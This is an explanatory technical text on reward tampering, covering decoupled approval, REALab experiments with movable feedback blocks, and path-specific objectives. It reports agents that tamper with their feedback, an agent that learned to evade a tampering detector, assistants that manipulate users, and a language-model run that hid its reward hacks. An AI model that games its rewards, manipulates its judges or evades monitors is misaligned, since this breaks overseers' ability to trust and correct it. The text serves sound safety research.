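The judge's true answer is about the old state, but the algorithm receives it through the new state, which the taken action has already influenced. *Corruption* is the difference between $D_{t+1}$ and $\tilde D_{t+1}$.

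For the personal assistant, the state includes the user's mood and sources of information. An action might be sending a certain text to a certain application. The true reward is the user's satisfaction, judged by the preferences they would have on reflection and before any manipulation. Corruption is the gap between those preferences and the ones the user reports. For example, an assistant that gets its user addicted to games may widen this gap.

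In *approval feedback*, each query is an action, and $\delta(s,k)$ is the judge's opinion of taking action $k$ in state $s$. If the judge prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$, then $\delta(s,a_1)>\delta(s,a_2)$. Unlike an ordinary reward, approval already accounts for an action's long-run consequences. The algorithm can therefore optimize it *myopically*, with $\gamma=0$, by crediting each action only for its own score.

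Uesato and colleagues also restrict the corruption to a form they call additive and *query-independent*:

$$c(s,k,d)=d+c_s$$

The offset $c_s$ may depend on the state, and therefore on what the agent has just done, but every possible query in that state receives the same offset. A button that adds ten points to the next score fits this description, as does a compliment that makes the user rate everything three points higher. A device that overwrites every score with the same number doesn't fit, and it would leave the algorithm nothing to learn from.

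### Score first, act afterwards

The idea is clearest in *human-in-the-loop approval*, a version that Uesato and colleagues consider impractical. The agent describes an action to a supervisor, the supervisor scores it, and the agent then carries it out. The agent may still tamper with the supervisor's judgment, but the supervisor scores the tampering action before it can affect them, so the action can't raise its own score. Tampering can raise the scores of later actions, but a myopic algorithm gives the earlier action no credit for those.

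Requiring a person to respond before every step makes the agent wait. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy. It carries out the first, the *taken action*, and the supervisor scores the second, the *query action*, whenever convenient. If the taken action tampers with the score, it may well inflate it, but the training step credits that score to the query action.

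Myopia alone would not prevent tampering. It removes the reason to set up future opportunities, but an agent trained on approval of its own actions still gains from any tampering it can do immediately. Uesato and colleagues expect this to matter in practice because people find it easier to judge large actions, such as "drive to the depot", than individual motor commands. One large action can set off a long series of small ones, which may include tampering.

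### The algorithm and its proof

*Decoupled approval policy gradients*, or DA-PG, changes one line of a standard training method. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, for instance the weights of a neural network. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Draw an action $a$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)$ and carry it out. Separately, draw a query $k$ from the same distribution.
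3. Receive the next state $s'$, which depends on $a$, and the possibly corrupted approval $\tilde d=c(s',k,\delta(s,k))$.
4. Update the parameters by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$$

Moving $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ makes $k$ more likely. The algorithm moves $\theta$ in that direction by an amount proportional to the approval $\tilde d$ and the learning rate $\alpha$, so a negative approval makes $k$ less likely. Setting $k=a$ in the second step gives ordinary policy-gradient training on approval.

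The main theorem states that under additive query-independent corruption, the average update is exactly what it would be with no corruption at all. To prove it, write $g(k)$ for the gradient and substitute $\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$:

$$\mathbb E[\tilde d\,g(k)]=\mathbb E[\delta(s,k)\,g(k)]+\mathbb E[c_{s'}\,g(k)]$$

The first term on the right is the uncorrupted update, so the proof only has to show that the second term is zero. The offset $c_{s'}$ depends on the taken action, $g(k)$ depends on the query, and the algorithm drew the two independently. The average of their product is therefore the product of their averages:

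$$\mathbb E[c_{s'}\,g(k)]=\mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E[g(k)]$$

Statisticians call $g$ the *score function* (no relation to the judge's scores), and its average is always zero:

$$\mathbb E[g(k)]=\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(k\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k\mid s)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The action probabilities must add up to 1, so no change to $\theta$ can make every action more likely. A bonus that is the same for every query therefore doesn't favor any action over another, and it cancels out when the update is averaged over queries.

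In standard training the query *is* the taken action, so the offset and the gradient both depend on $a$ and the product no longer splits. The extra term becomes

$$\mathbb E[c_{s'}\,g(a)]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[c_{s'}]$$

which is the direction that increases the average corruption. Standard training therefore pursues approval and corruption together, and its best policy picks the action that maximizes

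$$\delta(s,a)+\mathbb E[c_{s'}\mid s,a]$$

Uesato and colleagues show that the second term can outweigh the judge's preference even when the bonus from corruption is small. Suppose the judge prefers the honest action by a margin $m$, another action raises the chance of reaching a corrupted state by $\Delta$, and that state adds $L$ points. The other action has the higher expected score whenever $L>m/\Delta$. If the margin is 1 and the chance of corruption rises by 20 percentage points, any bonus above 5 is enough.

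The theorem concerns the average update, so it describes *update incentives*, the direction in which training pushes a policy at each step, rather than *convergence incentives*, the behavior at which training finally settles. For a policy that mixes two fixed strategies, with one parameter setting the proportions, the average update provably never lowers the true expected approval. Training also provably converges to the best policy when expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, so that it has a single peak. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, with or without tampering. A companion algorithm based on Q-learning has a convergence proof for small problems, but it needs a correction for how often it queries each action.

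### Two actions, with numbers

Uesato and colleagues give a small example with one honest action and one corrupting action. The honest action has a true approval of 1, and the corrupting action has a true approval of 0. Taking the corrupting action adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step.

Standard approval training scores each action when the agent takes it. The honest action gets 1 and the corrupting action gets $0+10=10$, so training favors the corrupting action.

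Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the corrupting action. With decoupling, every query has probability $p$ of receiving the bonus of 10, whichever action it is about. On average, a query about the honest action scores $1+10p$ and a query about the corrupting action scores $10p$. The honest action therefore scores 1 more, however often the agent tampers.

Individual updates are much less orderly than these averages. Suppose that $p=0.5$ and that a single parameter controls $p$ through the usual S-shaped logistic curve. The gradient is then $+0.5$ for a query about the corrupting action and $-0.5$ for one about the honest action. The four equally likely cases give these updates (an illustration made for this text, with the paper's numbers):

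| Action taken | Action queried | Observed score | Push toward corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | −0.5 |
| Honest | Corrupting | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupting | Honest | 11 | −5.5 |
| Corrupting | Corrupting | 10 | +5 |

The average push is $-0.25$, the same as it would be if nobody could tamper. In standard training, only the first and last rows can occur, and their average is $+2.25$. A decoupled agent can still get a strong push toward corruption when both draws are the corrupting action, as in the last row. The third row cancels that push over many steps, so a large bonus makes learning noisier without changing its average direction.

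DA-PG training leads to the honest policy even though a corrupt one would observe higher scores. Averaged over all four cases, the observed score is $1+9p$, which is 1 for a fully honest policy and 10 for a fully corrupt one. The algorithm compares queries with each other while the chance of corruption stays the same for all of them, so it doesn't search for the policy with the highest observed score. Because the protection comes from how the algorithm assigns credit, a causal influence diagram that treated the whole policy as one decision and the observed score as its utility would still contain a path through the corruption. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyze the learning algorithm itself instead of assuming an objective for the agent. A developer who trained ten agents this way and kept the one with the highest observed score would bring back some of the pressure that decoupling had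 removed.

The judge in this example doesn't need to know that corruption is possible. Uesato and colleagues call such a judge *tampering-agnostic*, and they count this as a major advantage over methods that detect and penalize tampering. If a detector misses one form of tampering, the AI still has an incentive to find that form. With decoupling, the AI gains nothing extra from an undetected form as long as the corruption is query-independent. But if the judge approves of a tampering action as much as the honest one, training favors neither, so Uesato and colleagues suggest combining decoupling with a detector.

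### When an action praises itself

Everything so far relies on the bonus being the same for all queries, an assumption that Uesato and colleagues say is too strong for many real settings. It fails when there are *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the observed score specifically for queries about themselves. An assistant's compliment may lift its user's mood and raise every rating equally, which fits the assumption. But if the assistant persuades its user that a good assistant should offer compliments, only the ratings of compliments go up, while those of frank replies stay the same.

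A small change to the two-action example shows the damage. (This calculation is also an illustration made for this text, not a result from the paper.) Suppose the agent gets the 10 points only when it both takes the corrupting action and asks about it. A query about the honest action now always scores 1. A query about the corrupting action scores 10 if the agent also takes that action, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise, so its average is $10p$. The corrupting action therefore has the higher average score once $p$ exceeds 0.1.

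| Chance $p$ of taking the corrupting action | Honest query | Corrupting query | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | Honest action |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 0.50 | 1 | 5 | Corrupting action |

Below the threshold, the average update makes corruption rarer, which lowers the corrupting action's average score and makes corruption rarer still. Above it, these effects reverse and corruption becomes more and more common. An agent that starts out choosing between the two actions at random will end up corrupt.

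Decoupling still helps here. Standard training would compare 10 with 1 from the first step and favor corruption at any value of $p$, while the decoupled agent stays honest if it starts below the threshold. Uesato and colleagues suspect that this holds more generally, and that a guarantee could still be possible if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof to future work. The example suggests how rare these actions would need to be, since the threshold equals the honest action's lead in true approval divided by the size of the bonus. A bonus of 1,000 would lower it to 0.001. This protection matters most for more capable agents, but they can presumably find larger bonuses, which would weaken it.

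Corruption can also break the additive rule without favoring the action that causes it. Suppose a user would give a frank reply five stars and a flattering one four, and a good mood adds a star to everything. The scale stops at five, so both replies get five stars when the user is in a good mood. The frank reply still gets a higher rating on steps where the user's mood is normal, so its average lead shrinks but doesn't reverse. Whether the corruption favors the wrong queries therefore matters more than whether it is exactly the same for all of them.

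### What the judge has to know

Decoupling protects the judge's opinion on its way to the learning algorithm, but if the opinion itself is bad, the algorithm will still train the agent to follow it. The theory assumes that the judge knows the environment well enough that an agent which always takes the most approved action also does best in the long run. Uesato and colleagues state this assumption and say that how to satisfy it is an important open question. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which studies a related short-sighted method, makes the same point about recommender systems, where the main difficulty is constructing approval that tracks real value to the user instead of engagement.

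Even a well-informed judge can give harmful scores. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur expects a score of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying put, so he drives. Hugh should have based the score on what Arthur knew, or given a terrible score for driving onto a collapsing bridge and a score only slightly below the best for staying put when the bridge would have held.

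Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally also reflect what will happen if *this* agent carries on from here, not what a perfect agent would achieve. For example, the judge should not approve of an assistant starting a complicated tax return if it will get stuck halfway, even though starting would be a good idea for an expert. But the agent changes throughout training, so the judge's scores would have to keep changing too, which people may find unnatural.

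Decoupling makes judging harder because the judge often has to score an action that never happens. A supervisor can sometimes wait to see how a taken action turns out, but has to imagine the result of a query that was never carried out, such as how a customer would have answered an email that the assistant drafted but never sent. Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* had already noted that letting a system perform a task gives the operator direct evidence of how well it does, but may also give the system a chance to interfere with the evaluation. Uesato and colleagues hope that better tools for judges will help. One proposal has the trained agent assist its own supervisor, and another has AI systems debate each other to make the supervisor's task easier, but both bring an AI system back into the process that produces the scores.

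### From training to new situations

The main theorem covers any policy with adjustable parameters, including a neural network, but it describes only the average update in a given state. A network also applies what it learned in one state to others, including states it has never encountered. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could still have an incentive to tamper after training with checks that prevented all tampering. They suggest starting with simpler learners, such as linear models, whose generalization researchers can analyze mathematically.

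In 2014, Christiano raised the related worry that selecting agents for the approval they earn in tests might produce an agent with some other aim that happened to earn approval there. He compared this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness without making them reliably maximize it. Decoupling keeps tampering from earning credit during training, but it doesn't let developers inspect the trained agent's aims.

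## How decoupled approval performed in tests

The theorem for decoupled approval doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained this way will avoid tampering with its feedback. Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues developed at the AI company DeepMind to study tampering.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

Most simulators send the agent its reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, all feedback instead passes through *registers*, which are physical objects that the agent can push, carry or throw. The usual register is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them along one axis is the number it stores. To send a score, the judge's program moves one of the blocks, the *offset block*, to the right position, and the learning algorithm then reads the distance.

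The program places the offset block relative to the original position of the other block, the *base block*. If the agent pushes the offset block, it spoils only the next reading, because the program puts the block back when it gives the following score. If the agent moves the base block, every later reading is off by the same amount. Kumar and colleagues use the first case to represent a brief distortion of what a person reports, and the second to represent a lasting change in the person's preferences. A compliment that raises one rating is like pushing the offset block, and making a user permanently more generous is like moving the base block.

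The corruption comes from the simulator's ordinary physics, so the designers don't have to list in advance which actions count as tampering.

### The Unlock Door task

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent explores a large room with small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which unlocks when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

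A neural network acts as the judge. Uesato and colleagues first trained an agent on a version of the task with secure rewards, which reached it directly and not through blocks. They then used that agent's estimates $Q(s,k)$ of how well each action $k$ would turn out in the long run from state $s$. The approval for a query is the estimate for that action minus the average over all the available actions $\mathcal A$:

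$$\delta(s,k)=Q(s,k)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{k'\in\mathcal A}Q(s,k')$$

Positive approval means that an action is better than average. The judge bases approval only on the apples an action leads to and adds no penalty for tampering.

The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the score written to the register and the score read back from it ever differed by more than 10. This measure also counts accidents, and Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from carelessness. They recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving blocks, but it still disturbed them enough to be counted as tampering in 6% of episodes, so a rate of about 6% doesn't indicate an incentive to tamper.

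| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on observed rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent ignored the apples and went straight to moving the blocks. It observed returns roughly 300 times as large as those in the secure version, but its true return was only 1.0. The agent trained with decoupled policy gradients tampered no more often than the agent with secure rewards, and its return was nearly as high.

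### Short-sightedness and decoupling

Myopic approval accounted for about four-fifths of the total drop in tampering, and decoupling accounted for the rest. Myopic approval cut tampering from 78% to 18% with policy gradients and to 26% with Q-learning. Decoupling then cut these rates to 6% and 12%. Under myopic approval, the agent both stopped planning for later scores and began to learn from a well-informed judge instead of from raw points. Uesato and colleagues credit the myopia, because a myopic agent has no reason to create opportunities for later tampering.

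The agents' behavior supports this explanation. The myopic agent without decoupling gathered apples as intended until its route passed near a register. Then it picked up or threw the block, because doing so raised the next score. The decoupled agent passed the same blocks and kept gathering apples.

Decoupling looks more important when tampering is measured against the 6% baseline. It removed all of the remaining tampering above that baseline with policy gradients, and 14 of the 20 percentage points above it with Q-learning.

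Uesato and colleagues warn against extrapolating from this split. Myopia may be enough when every opportunity to tamper lies far from the path of good behavior, but not when good behavior brings the agent close to one. In REALab, the experimenters partly chose this distance. Kumar and colleagues report that agents could solve their tasks without noticing that the blocks moved, and that in several experiments the researchers had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples. When the registers were too far away, the agents never discovered tampering. An assistant rated by its own user is always close to an opportunity to tamper, because every reply reaches the person who scores it.

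In a second experiment, Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with 10 states and 4 actions. Every state added its own offset to the observed score, and these offsets were larger in scale than the true rewards. Each action led to the various states with randomly drawn probabilities, so a single step could reach a highly corrupted state. The judge was an agent trained in the uncorrupted version of the same world, and a run succeeded if the new agent earned more than 80% of the judge's true return. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in all 1,000 worlds, while myopic approval without decoupling succeeded in only 35%. On average, the agents without decoupling observed higher approval but earned less true reward.

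These worlds exactly satisfy the theorem's assumption about corruption, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the theorem works in practice. The 35% result is more informative because it shows how little myopia achieves by itself when the agent can tamper in its next step.

### A judge that dislikes tampering

In another REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the agent has to collect objects that add points and avoid objects that subtract them. The experimenters trained the judge to avoid tampering, using a penalty based on the difference between true and observed reward. Standard training, which didn't use this judge, led to tampering in 68% of episodes and a return of 1.6. Every myopic agent tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Adding decoupling changed the return from 14.4 to 13.7 for myopic policy gradients and from 10.0 to 13.4 for myopic Q-learning.

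Decoupling therefore made no useful difference to tampering in Seek-Avoid. Uesato and colleagues attribute the low tampering rates to the judge. When they used a judge that was indifferent to tampering, the agent that supplied its opinions often disturbed the registers itself, and agents trained on its approval did too. Decoupling passes the judge's opinions to the learner accurately, even if the judge sees nothing wrong with knocking over a register. The judge that produced the low rates learned from a direct comparison between the true reward and the corrupted reward, which requires information that real designers lack.

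### How far the REALab results reach

The REALab figures average only two training runs per method, evaluated over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20 points across three runs. The gaps of 12 and 14 points between decoupled and ordinary approval in Unlock Door are therefore much larger than the observed variation, but the small gain in return with policy gradients, from 13.4 to 13.7, is not.

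The approval-trained agents took about 100 million steps, with a simulated judge scoring their queries. No group of people could provide that many ratings. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned the Atari game Bowling from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, partly because they also learned from unscored experience. That suggests the number of ratings could be far lower, but their own experiments don't show how decoupling would perform with so little data. The experiments also don't capture how much harder it is for a human supervisor to score an action that never happens, because the simulated judge scores it as easily as one that does.

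The registers also limit the results because they let the agent shift all later scores by a constant or disturb the current one, but not permanently raise the scores of particular actions. Kumar and colleagues list this as a shortcoming of REALab, which therefore has no good equivalent of a lasting self-aggrandizing action, such as persuading a user to value compliments. Still, Uesato and colleagues say that REALab doesn't strictly satisfy their assumption about corruption, so the low tampering rates are some evidence that the method tolerates small violations.

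Trials with imitation learning show why a constant shift does so little harm to approval. Agents were trained to copy a demonstrator and received its chosen action as a code number. With secure feedback, these agents earned 14.0 and tampered in 8% of episodes. When the code number passed through a register, one version earned about half as much and another about a quarter. Random movements often shifted a block for the rest of the episode. Such a shift adds the same amount to every approval score, so the better action still scores higher. In imitation learning, however, it can turn the code for one action into the code for another.

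Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a unit test, a basic check that a design should pass before anyone relies on it. Tampering there is reason for serious suspicion of a method, but one that passes may still fail with people, because there are many more ways to influence a person than to tamper with a pair of blocks.

### How Q-learning can reinforce tampering without a causal path

The Q-learning version of decoupled approval needs an extra correction, and removing it reveals a less obvious source of tampering. In this version, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,k)$ of the approval that each action $k$ would receive in each state $s$. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. It follows this rule twice at each step, once for the taken action and once for the query, and then moves the query's estimate toward the observed score $\tilde d$:

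$$Q(s,k)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k)+\alpha\,\tilde d$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. In the earlier two-action example, the true approvals are 1 and 0, with a bonus of 10 whenever the agent takes the corrupting action. At any given moment, a query about the honest action has the higher expected score. But when Uesato and colleagues used the same step size for both queries, the estimate for the corrupting action was higher almost all the time.

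This happens because the agent's behavior changes during training. Suppose the corrupting action has the higher estimate. The agent mostly takes that action, so most scores include the bonus of 10. It also mostly asks about that action, so the corrupting estimate stays close to 10. Its rare queries about the honest action usually score 11, which slowly raises the honest estimate until it is higher than the corrupting one. The agent then mostly takes the honest action, so most scores no longer include the bonus. It also mostly asks about the honest action, which now scores only 1, so the honest estimate drops quickly. The agent rarely asks about the corrupting action during this period, so that estimate stays high and again exceeds the honest one.

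This is *confounding*, in which a common cause, here the agent's policy, makes two things occur together although neither affects the other. The action taken and the query are independent at any single step, but over training the agent asks about the corrupting action most often during the periods when it also takes that action. Most of the inflated scores therefore go to queries about corruption. Training would teach the agent to tamper even though a causal influence diagram of one step would show no path from the query to the corruption.

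The correction, called importance weighting, takes larger steps for queries that the agent rarely makes. If $M(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, $\pi_K(k\mid s)$ is the probability of asking about $k$, and $\alpha_0$ is a constant, the step size is

$$\alpha=\frac{\alpha_0}{M(s)\,\pi_K(k\mid s)}$$

The agent makes the query with probability $\pi_K(k\mid s)$, so this probability cancels when we average over queries. Each estimate then has the same average step size, $\beta=\alpha_0/M(s)$. Under query-independent corruption, the expected offset is also the same for every query and cancels when we compare two of them. The expected change in the gap between two estimates is

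$$\beta\left[\big(\delta(s,k_1)-\delta(s,k_2)\big)-\big(Q(s,k_1)-Q(s,k_2)\big)\right]$$

The gap therefore moves toward the true difference in approval, and provably converges to it in small problems. In the example, losing the bonus now lowers both estimates at the same average rate, so the honest action's estimate can stay higher. Policy gradients don't need a separate correction because their update already divides by the probability of the query.

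Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times on the two-action example from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the estimates favored the honest action on more than 80% of steps. Decoupled Q-learning met this standard in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% without it, while ordinary approval Q-learning never met it. In a parallel test, decoupled policy gradients favored the honest action in 95% of runs, and ordinary approval policy gradients in none. In the remaining 5% of decoupled runs, the policy was so likely to choose the corrupt action at the start that it hardly ever tried the honest one.

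Decoupling without the correction still helped when the agent started out unlikely to tamper, because the misleading correlation was then weak. In Unlock Door, the uncorrected version tampered in 19% of episodes, compared with 12% for the corrected version and 26% for ordinary approval. Even the corrected version stayed above the 6% baseline, possibly because the correction works less well when the estimates are stored in a neural network, where adjusting one can disturb others.

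### A detector that the agent learned to evade

Uesato and colleagues also tried leaving the learning algorithm alone and penalizing any tampering they detected. They trained a neural network on labeled examples to estimate the probability of tampering, then subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to that probability. Since the agent could cancel the penalty by moving more blocks, they also ended the episode whenever the probability passed 50%.

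The detector performed very well in initial tests. On a standard agent it had not been trained on, it caught every episode with tampering. It also cut the secure-reward agent's tampering from 6% to 2% without ending any of its episodes early. But when the experimenters trained an agent on corruptible rewards with the detector in place, the agent tampered in 84% of episodes and earned a true return of just 1.2. In 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cutoff. It had learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each one a little at a time, whereas the standard agent moved one block straight into position.

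The agent discovered this trick later in training than the standard agent discovered ordinary tampering. Designers who checked too early could have concluded that the penalty worked, and a detector with the same blind spot would still have missed the trick later. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining a detector with decoupling, and also using one to decide whether to release a system.

A language model at Google showed a similar effect. The Gemini 4 Argon safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, talk of reward hacking (unintended shortcuts to a high score) fell by 61%, but signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

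A brief search found no later test of decoupled approval on a language model. In a chat, the method would send the user one reply and have the judge score another, drawn separately from the same model. The closest language-model experiments test short-sighted training without that separation.

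## Path-specific objectives: ignoring effects that pass through the judge

Decoupled approval lets an action corrupt the judge, but credits the inflated score to a separately drawn action. A path-specific objective gives the agent credit for helping but not for what it gains by influencing the judge. For example, an assistant would receive the rating its reply would have earned if it had helped just as much but the user's mood and opinions had developed as though the assistant had sent some ordinary reply. Farquhar and colleagues developed this as a general method for any part of the world, such as a human judge, that an agent should not use as a means to an end.

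### Delicate state and stability

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* when it is both subtle, meaning designers would struggle to write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to decide which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and a system that tried to change people's beliefs could do a lot of damage.

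Something can be subtle for several reasons. Sometimes no acceptable ranking exists, as with political views, or designers don't trust themselves to write one down. Sometimes a correct rule can't be enforced. If the delicate thing is the machinery that computes the reward, that machinery may no longer penalize tampering once the agent has altered it. The law may also forbid a reward, such as rewarding a trading system for moving a market price. Finally, designers may want to keep roles separate, much as courts apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

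Leaving the delicate part out of the reward formula doesn't stop an AI from learning to influence it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender was rewarded only for clicks, but it still learned to polarize its users.

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects of ordinary behavior are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots, but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computing. If a program makes you type "delete" and the names of your files before it erases them, this prevents accidental deletion but doesn't hinder a malicious person, whereas a secret password would stop both. Path-specific objectives suit things that are protected against accidents but not against deliberate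 manipulation.

Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. Much depends on whether this is true.

### Effects along chosen paths

The method borrows an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who in 2001 introduced a way to separate the routes by which a cause produces its effect. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates it with the AIDS drug AZT. In the paper's simplified model, AZT affects survival directly but can also cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. The pneumonia and both treatments also affect survival.

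A trial that gives AZT to some patients and not to others measures all of this together. A researcher who wants to know what AZT would do without side effects can imagine a patient who takes the drug, but whose pneumonia and headaches are what they would have been without it. Comparing this imagined patient's survival with the same patient's survival without AZT gives the effect along the direct arrow alone. A patient who would have caught pneumonia anyway still has it in both cases.

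In general, let $G$ be the causal graph and $g$ the set of arrows to keep. We want the effect on $Y$ of changing $X$ from a default value $\bar x$ to $x$, transmitted only along $g$. Every variable $V_i$ has a function $f_i$ that computes it from its parents and from background conditions $u$. Split the parents into those whose arrows into $V_i$ belong to $g$, written $pa_i(g)$, and the rest, written $pa_i(\bar g)$. Then replace the function by

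$$f_i^{\,g}(pa_i(g),u)=f_i\big(pa_i(g),\,pa_i(\bar g)^{*},\,u\big)$$

where the star means "the value these parents would have had under $\bar x$". The *path-specific effect* is the ordinary effect in this modified model:

$$SE_g(x,\bar x;Y,u)=Y_x(u)-Y_{\bar x}(u)$$

A cut arrow therefore still carries a value, but it is always the default one.

### The objective and the incentive it removes

Farquhar and colleagues split the state at each time $t$ into a robust part $S_t$ and a delicate part $Z_t$. The agent's action $A_t$ can affect the delicate part directly, as when a compliment lifts a user's mood. It can also do so indirectly, by changing the robust part, as when a link in a reply leads the user to an article that makes them angry an hour later. The objective cuts the arrows into $Z$ from both the actions and the robust state, from the present step onward, and keeps the arrows out of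 $Z$.

For a candidate action $a$, the *path-specific objective* is the path-specific effect on total reward $\mathcal U$ of taking $a$ instead of a default action $\bar a$, assuming that the agent will follow some policy $\pi$ afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues show that, apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate, it equals

$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\,\mathbf Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the return when the agent takes $a$ and then follows $\pi$, with the delicate state set to the values $\mathbf Z_{\bar a}$ it would have had after $\bar a$.

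This provably removes the control incentive. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over $Z$ only if its diagram contains a path from the action through $Z$ to a utility node. If training on the path-specific objective succeeds, the resulting agent is optimal for the cut diagram, which has no path from the action to $Z$. The agent can still affect $Z$ in the real world, but it gains nothing by doing so.

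In the earlier example, where the assistant's rating was quality plus mood, a flattering reply (5 + 3) beat a frank one (6 + 0). If the frank reply is the default, the mood counts as 0 for both replies, and the frank reply wins by 6 to 5. If the flattering reply is the default, the mood counts as 3 for both, and the frank reply wins by 9 to 8.

The default didn't matter there because mood adds the same amount to every reply. Suppose instead that a cheerful user develops a taste for compliments and gives the flattering reply 2 extra points. With the frank default, the frank reply still wins by 6 to 5, but with the flattering default, it loses by 10 to 9. The objective doesn't reward the assistant for creating the taste, but the assistant still caters to the taste that the flattering default created. So the designer has to choose the default carefully.

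### Three ways to fill in what would have happened

Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to estimate the natural course of the delicate state $n$ steps ahead, given the present state $(s_t,z_t)$.

| Method | Value used for the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | $\bar z\sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ | A trustworthy policy $\bar\pi$ and a simulation of the whole system |
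| State baseline | $\bar z\sim\hat p(z_{t+n}\mid z_t,s_t)$ | A rule $\hat p$ for how the delicate state tends to change |
| Fixed state | $\bar z=z_t$ | A record of the present state, and reason to expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled. For an assistant, it would mean simulating how the user's mood and opinions would develop if a simple, well-understood assistant answered instead. The other two baselines are shortcuts for when nobody can simulate that much. If the designer instead uses the mood and opinions that the agent's own actions would produce, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning, with all its incentives to influence the user.

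Whatever the method, the filled-in value must not depend on anything the action affects, or the objective will again include effects that pass through the judge. A company that surveyed its users after every conversation and entered the answers as their "natural" opinions would make this mistake. Farquhar and colleagues add that the value must not depend on the agent's current policy either, because otherwise the standard proofs that training converges would no longer apply.

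The two shortcuts also imply different views about how people should change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) warns that ignoring changes in a person's preferences, as an objective based on a frozen preference model does, is likely to lock in the old ones. Judging the AI by the preferences the person would have developed without it avoids that, but gives up on the AI helping the person develop better ones.

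The 2024 paper also finds that judging by natural preferences can leave unwanted incentives to influence people. One possible reason is that a person's real preferences still determine their actions, so a system can gain by changing those preferences to change the actions. The path-specific objective removes this incentive because it uses the natural value of the delicate state throughout the calculation, including where that state affects later events. But it doesn't tell a designer which changes in a person are good, and Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

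### The person on the path

In a small example of how such an agent behaves, its task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is always open, but the ice cream melts before the agent arrives, so the reward is small. The short way offers a much larger reward, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
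|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Reward 0, person falls in the river | Reward 0 |

The standard agent barges, takes the short way and gets a reward of 10. A fixed-state baseline instead scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Barging and then taking the short way is therefore worth 0, because the short way is still treated as blocked. The long way is worth 1, so the agent takes it.

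The agent still takes the person's position into account. If the person falls into the river by accident, the baseline starts with them there, and the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that chose randomly 10% of the time. It sometimes barged by mistake and then took the open path, which raised its average return from 1 to 1.43.

They also scored each agent with a penalty of 11 for barging, which the agents never saw. The standard agent got $10-11=-1$, the path-specific agent got 1, and the clumsy version of the path-specific agent got 0.9. In a case this simple, a designer could have written the penalty into the reward, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

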